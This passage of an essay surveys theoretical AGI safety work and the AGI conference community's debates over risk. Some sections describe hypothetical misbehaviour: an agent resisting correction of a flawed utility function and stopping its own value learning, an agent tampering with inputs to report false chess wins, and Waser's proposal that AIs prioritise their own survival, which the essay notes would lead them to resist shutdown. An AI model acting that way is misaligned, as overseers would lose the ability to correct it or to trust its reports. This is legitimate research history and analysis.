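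The realistic agent uses the same kind of calculation as Orseau and Ring's, which may seem to conflict with the Simpleton Gambit. The results are compatible because Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications, whereas in the gambit they do. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a less artificial case, in which others can partly observe an AGI's utility function and adjust their behaviour to it. The AGI might then change that function to become a more credible bargaining partner or a worse target for blackmail.

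A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If the designers made a mistake, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its values over time by updating its utility function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent tampering with inputs, so the chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. Everitt and colleagues noted all three problems. They also noted that their agents know in advance what each modification will do, whereas a real agent would have to find out.

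### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), another paper from Hutter's group at the same conference, dealt with the death of an agent. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observations can take no further action.

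An agent's model of its environment can give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2016) treats the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, and proves that it affects the agent's choices in the same way as a permanent state with a reward of 0. That value follows from the sum used to calculate expected reward, in which a future without observations contributes nothing, and not from a designer's choice.

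Because death is always worth 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can expect an average reward of 0.6 per step if it lives. With rewards between 0 and 1, life is worth more than death, so the agent avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and life brings an average of −0.4 per step. Death is then worth more than life, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this shift would make no difference because it would lower the value of every option equally.

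Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, perhaps before it became dangerous to anyone else, and its designers would not have to specify when to shut it down. They added that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant problem.

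A further problem is that an agent learning about its environment cannot learn from its own death. Suppose that under one hypothesis the agent has a 10% risk of death at every step, that under another it has none, and that both predict the same observations as long as it survives. If the agent survives ten steps, the risky hypothesis loses about 65% of its weight relative to the safe one, because the probability of surviving that long under it was only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows falls to zero, even if the true risk is high. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, is deadly.

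Treating the shortfall as death is open to dispute. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in the 2025 conference proceedings, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong arguments that the shortfall and death tend to coincide. The paper offers a different interpretation, in which the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over possible continuations and plans for the worst case.

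If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and the two interpretations give the same value. But if rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent can no longer avoid negative rewards through the missing probability, and the suicidal behaviour disappears.

The choice of interpretation can also make an agent more reckless. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. If the agent interprets the ending as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it interprets the ending as ignorance, it assumes that it will keep receiving at least 1, the lowest possible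 reward in the example, and always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter called their analysis exploratory and conceded that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst.

### Agents that their own world computes

All of these models keep some part of the agent outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed that part. Their agent is a block of bits in the environment's memory, and the environment itself carries out the agent's computations. If *π*ₜ stands for the contents of the block at step *t* and *γ*ₜ for the weight of that step, the value of a sequence of contents is

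*V*(*π*₁ … *π*ₜ₋₁) = Σ *ρ*(*π*ₜ | *π*₁ … *π*ₜ₋₁) · [*γ*ₜ · *u*(*π*₁ … *π*ₜ) + *V*(*π*₁ … *π*ₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible next contents *π*ₜ. The equation has no step at which an agent picks the best action. The only choice left is the one that the programmers make at the start, when they look for the initial contents *π*₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring gave the example of a survival agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a critical pattern, its "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the pattern lasts. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial design might have to notice and avoid them. After the first few steps, it may no longer be clear which cells belong to the agent.

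Some critics found the framework too general or too hard to use. Orseau told MIRI in 2013 that it was meant to resemble the real world, and that if that is difficult, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". Wyeth and Hutter made a similar complaint in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They granted that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubted that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

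One such problem is how an agent can trust its successor. Orseau and Ring's 2011 agent had an oracle to work out what any new program would do, but a real agent must reason about a program at least as complicated as itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, AGI 2014) studies an agent that departs from a default action only when it has a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good.

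Before this agent installs a successor that works in the same way, it has to show that whatever the successor proves will be true. But if both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. The agent therefore cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

Adding an axiom that the successor is trustworthy makes the system inconsistent and leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares gave the example of an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually, no matter when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have proof that someone will press it later. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

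One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system, but an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times. Another allows unlimited rewrites but covers only a restricted class of statements, such as the statement that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. Fallenstein and Soares found neither fully satisfying.

Recent work has concentrated on agents that include themselves in their predictions. The simplest way to build one is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail. Their environment repeats the agent's last action back to it, yet for some sequences of actions the agent never settles on the correct prediction. The proof relies on a sequence chosen to make the prediction fail, which the agent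 might never produce by itself. They also proved that the agent learns any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

They thought more highly of an approach from MIRI that uses "reflective oracles", which let an agent reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. But the approach still assumes unlimited computing power, and they considered it unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

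*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. The agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns about them as it learns about everything else, so its behaviour becomes evidence about similar agents. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory prescribes defection because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two identical copies of the agent can cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice. The paper shows that this expectation follows from the preference for short programs. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents, so it has a higher prior probability.

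## How the AGI community has treated safety

Orseau and Ring presented their results to a conference of people who want to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the series, was then in a public dispute with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that regarded advanced AI as a threat to human survival. (In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI.)

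The Singularity Institute had helped fund Goertzel's open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008. He had held the title of director of research at the institute and was still an adviser in 2010. But when he blogged about his project, readers influenced by the institute replied that they hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in October 2010 with a post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published.

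### The "Scary Idea"

The idea, in Goertzel's wording, is that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from conversations and online material. The argument has four premises, and he was not fully convinced by any of them.

| Premise | Goertzel's response |
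|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but high intelligence might bring some empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history, exist in many forms and seem robust. |
| At some level of intelligence, an AGI will probably improve itself very rapidly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be fairly gradual. |
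| Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist. | Unknown. It depends on features of the AGI that experiments have yet to identify. |

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine relies on the current laws of physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody has. He expected any AGI that runs on realistic hardware to be somewhat unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power.

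He accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he worried more about "nasty humans" who might use early AGIs for mass destruction or hastily build a superhuman one. He planned to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He thought stopping before then would be a very bad idea, because AGI could cure diseases that are killing people now.

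These objections give reason to doubt that harm is "highly likely", but they do not show that the risk is small. Goertzel admitted that he could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, or of a good outcome if one happened. His plan also depends on a slow takeoff, because an artificial toddler must remain a toddler long enough for people to study it and decide whether to pause.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) resumed the dispute in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, conceded that it should have published a clear, formal case for its positions years earlier. Goertzel stood by his post but mostly agreed with Muehlhauser's recent paper, because it argued only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value.

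Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a superintelligent machine could have a very stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought that a machine with this goal would keep it, for the reasons Omohundro gave in 2008. Goertzel suspected that no such machine is possible, because real intelligent systems are only partly driven by explicit goals and would drift away from such a goal. He called this a strong intuition and said he had no rigorous argument for it. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes an agent that consistently maximises a utility function, and Goertzel doubted that a real AGI would be one.

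### Two proposals in the 2011 volume

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute gave part of the missing argument in "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI", a six-page paper in the volume that Schmidhuber and colleagues edited. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that reliably benefits people and doesn't harm them.

Yudkowsky began with a beginner's program that printed its totals before calculating them. The student who wrote it thought the computer should have reordered the steps, since the right answer was obvious. He argued that an AGI would not correct its designers' mistakes either, because it has no separate mind that reads the code and works out what they meant. For the same reason, it would not rebel against its code. An AGI given the right utility function would want to keep it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

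The difficulty is finding the right function. In 2001, ten years before his model-based utility functions, Bill Hibbard proposed machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and treat it as their own reward. Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example, objecting that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be better than any human at telling a smiley face from a happy person.

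In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky answered that the machine learns its concept of happiness from examples. If no example shows that a microscopic smiley face doesn't count, the simplest rule that fits the examples may include it. Even a machine that excluded such faces would still aim to turn all available matter into smiling human faces, so better recognition doesn't help if the machine has learned to recognise the wrong thing.

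Yudkowsky argued that a nearly complete list of values could fail badly. A machine that valued only life and happiness might rewire people to be happy without freedom. He compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which still would not reach him. He suggested that an AI should learn human values in detail, by reasoning about how people think and perhaps by inspecting their brains, and then work out what people would value after reflection.

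Goertzel rejected the idea that human values are fragile, observing that they survive gradual change in people. Yudkowsky described a different kind of fragility, in which a powerful optimiser can do great harm if its designers leave out a single value. The history of human values is no evidence against that. But his paper does not address how likely or how fast a takeoff would be, so it supports only part of the Scary Idea.

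Mark Waser of Books International attacked Friendly AI in the same volume with "Rational Universal Benevolence". His main target was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Waser asked what would happen if people's wishes diverged, and quoted Yudkowsky's admission that an 80% majority might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He also objected that the plan leaves humanity with no fallback if it fails and gives the AI no rights.

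Waser proposed giving AIs and people the same moral status. Anything that has goals and can learn to pursue them better would qualify if it accepted one overriding rule, to live cooperatively with others. It could otherwise pursue any goals and put its own survival first. Those who accepted the rule would protect one another and charge outsiders for the cost of guarding against them, which Waser called a "stupidity tax".

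Waser argued that an AI would keep to the bargain out of self-interest, because conflict wastes resources. This is doubtful if the AI is far more powerful than everyone else, an objection Fox and Shulman had already raised. Waser answered that no agent can be sure that a stronger one won't appear later and punish it. He also wrote that conflict is wasteful even between humans and rainforests, but this example weakens his case because people have kept clearing rainforests. An AI that puts its own survival first would also have a reason to resist its designers if they tried to switch it off.

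### A prize for theory

Judging by their titles, five of the 54 papers in the 2011 volume, or about 9%, concern safe or intended behaviour: Orseau and Ring's two, and those by Dewey, Yudkowsky and Waser. Dewey and Yudkowsky both worked at the Singularity Institute, so the conference printed its critics as well as its own members. (A count by title is rough and may miss papers that deal with safety in passing.)

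Orseau and Ring also won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, worth $1,000. The citation, in AGI Conference's *Prizes*, praised their papers as important steps in bridging the gap between the mathematical theory of AGI and "the real-world business of creating AGI systems", but didn't mention safety or risk.

This is only weak evidence that the organisers overlooked the danger. In the abstract of their paper on self-modification, Orseau and Ring asked whether agents would change themselves "toward their own detriment" and did not mention harm to people. The organisers described the work much as Orseau and Ring had. Still, the organisers valued results about how an ideal agent goes wrong mainly as a contribution to building AGI.

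### Pei Wang's case for education

Goertzel disagreed with the Singularity Institute largely about probabilities. Pei Wang of Temple University, a co-editor of the 2008 proceedings, disagreed with it about what an AGI would be. He explained his view in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* of April 2012.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so he doesn't count AIXI as intelligent, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang said that almost everything Muehlhauser had written about AIXI-like systems was irrelevant to NARS, Wang's own system, and to most other AGI projects. The same objection would apply to Orseau and Ring's agents.

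Wang expected an adaptive system to derive new goals from its experience that need not follow logically from the goals its designers gave it. Its behaviour would therefore depend mainly on its education. Designers could not guarantee a "safe AI", just as parents cannot guarantee that their baby will never become a criminal. Even an AI with perfect goals could do harm out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. He thought researchers would learn to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they would have to know how to build AGI before they could make it safe.

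He therefore rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities work. He thought nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of "imaginary risks" could do as much damage as risky research.

Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify making bird flu deadlier in order to learn how to be safe from it. He also argued that some safety problems, such as figuring out what people want, can be studied without a working AGI. Wang did not answer the bird flu question directly. His argument is a good reason not to expect guarantees, but it doesn't show that going ahead without them is wise. If education is the main safeguard and can fail, that is also a reason to be careful about how powerful the system being educated becomes.

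Wang agreed that AGI safety was important, but he reported that the AGI community had ignored Yudkowsky's approach because "people have not bothered to criticize it". This may have been true of most members, but it was an exaggeration, since Goertzel had criticised the approach at length in 2010 and Waser had done so in the conference's proceedings in 2011.

### Oxford, December 2012

Eight months later, the AGI conference met in Oxford alongside a conference on the risks of AGI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute hosted both. The PhilEvents announcement, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, described the risk conference as the first on its subject.

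Vincent Müller organised the AGI Impacts conference with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) reported that the organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. They had invited papers on all of AGI's impacts, but so many dealt with risks that Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the title of the resulting journal issue.

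Müller thanked the AGI community for its "openness to these issues of security". He wrote that its members had initiated the connection and that the vast majority of the roughly 150 participants in the main AGI meeting also attended the meeting on risks. This is the best evidence that the community was willing to listen, because it concerns what most participants did rather than what a few prominent members wrote. However, editors tend to be generous in their thanks, and people who were already in Oxford had little reason to leave.

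Some AGI researchers also contributed papers on safety. Goertzel's paper described how GOLEM might keep its original, benevolent goals while improving itself. Alexey Potapov, who later co-edited several volumes of the AGI proceedings, outlined with a colleague how an AIXI-like agent could learn its values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing a reward. Müller was unsure how much such work could achieve, and warned that research on the risks of an unknown technology could end up resembling theology more than science.

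The call for papers, published by the Oxford Martin School, also announced a $1,000 prize for the best AGI safety paper, open to people attending either conference. The Singularity Institute reported in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that Bill Hibbard won it for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", his AGI-12 paper about one agent that learns people's values and another that acts on them. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had used an older proposal of Hibbard's as an example of what not to do.

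The institute, not the AGI conference, funded the safety prize. The winner, Bill Hibbard, did not see himself as an AGI builder. *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012) quotes him as saying that IBM, Google or another large organisation would create AI, while he belonged to "a community studying potential dangers of AI". He compared his work to the study of climate change.

### Where the authors went

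Several of the people who raised safety at the conference became more involved with organisations that specialised in it. The Singularity Institute took on Hibbard as a research associate in the month he won its prize. It also took on Benja Fallenstein, then a mathematics student in Vienna, who co-wrote the 2014 AGI paper on whether an agent can trust its successor. Daniel Dewey, who had presented his paper on value learning as a member of the Singularity Institute, helped the Future of Humanity Institute run the Oxford meeting.

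In 2011 Tom Everitt, then at Stockholm University, won one of the conference's student prizes, which covered travel and registration. By 2016 he was working with Marcus Hutter on wireheading, self-modification and the death of agents, and in 2017 he co-edited the AGI proceedings. He later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher. Orseau also moved to DeepMind, which two members of the 2011 programme committee had co-founded.

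The dates don't fit well with the idea that these researchers left because the AGI community did not value safety. Everitt was still publishing on safety at the conference five years after his student prize, and he then helped edit its proceedings. Fallenstein presented work there after joining the institute. DeepMind also had money, computers and a stated interest in AGI, which would have attracted Orseau and Everitt regardless of how the conference had treated them.

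Research on the subject has split into theory and experiment. Hutter and Cole Wyeth were still presenting work on ideal agents at the 2025 conference, while researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI now measure reward-seeking in trained language models. Unlike the theory, these experiments require access to such models.

### The conference in 2025 and 2026

Safety is still a small part of the proceedings. According to the contents list in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, the first of the two 2025 volumes includes "Designing Safe SuperIntelligence" by Craig Kaplan and "Contemplative Superalignment" by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, and the second has three papers with "alignment" in their titles. Those five make up about 7% of the 72 papers, compared with about 9% (five of 54) in 2011. A looser count would add a few more, such as Wyeth and Hutter's paper, but the share would still be small. By comparison,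 twelve of the 72 titles mention consciousness.

The publisher lists ethics and safety among the topics of the 2025 volumes, edited by Iklé, Kolonin and Bennett. That year's programme also included a small workshop, advertised on PhilEvents under the title *Visualizing AI Alignment*, with a call for two-page papers on what it means for different models of intelligence to be aligned. For the 2026 volumes, edited by Iklé, Franz and colleagues, the publisher describes the theme as a search for the "fundamental structure of AGI" and does not mention safety, though a short sales text is poor evidence of what the 60 papers cover.

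The organisers describe the conference differently depending on the audience. In the AGI Society's *Call for Papers* for 2026, they told researchers that by meeting, "we accelerate our progress toward our common goal". They suggested 18 topics, from robotics to motivation and emotion, but none was safety or alignment. The list was not exhaustive, and a safety paper would fit under "Broader Implications of AGI".

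Publicity for the AGI conferences gave safety more prominence. The press release in CryptoNewz's *AGI Society announces 19th annual summit on human level artificial intelligence* listed "safety and alignment protocols" among the key themes. Catenaa's *AGI Conference to Convene Researchers in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the conference chair, Matthew Iklé, stressed the need for careful development as capabilities grow.

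Invezz's *AGI 26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) lists four prizes, worth $3,500 in total, for the best idea, progress toward AGI, the best paper and the best student paper. None is specifically for safety, and neither were the three prizes that AGI Conference's *Prizes* lists for 2015. A safety paper could still win a general award, as Orseau and Ring's did.

Goertzel has continued to debate the risks of AGI. In 2010, he counted Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) responded at length to Bostrom's book of the same name, which he summarised as a case for heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps for restricting its development to a few government-approved researchers. His contributions to the 2025 proceedings include "OpenCog Hyperon: A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI" (ASI is artificial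 superintelligence). The title fits his 2010 position that the way to make AGI beneficial is to build it and learn along the way.
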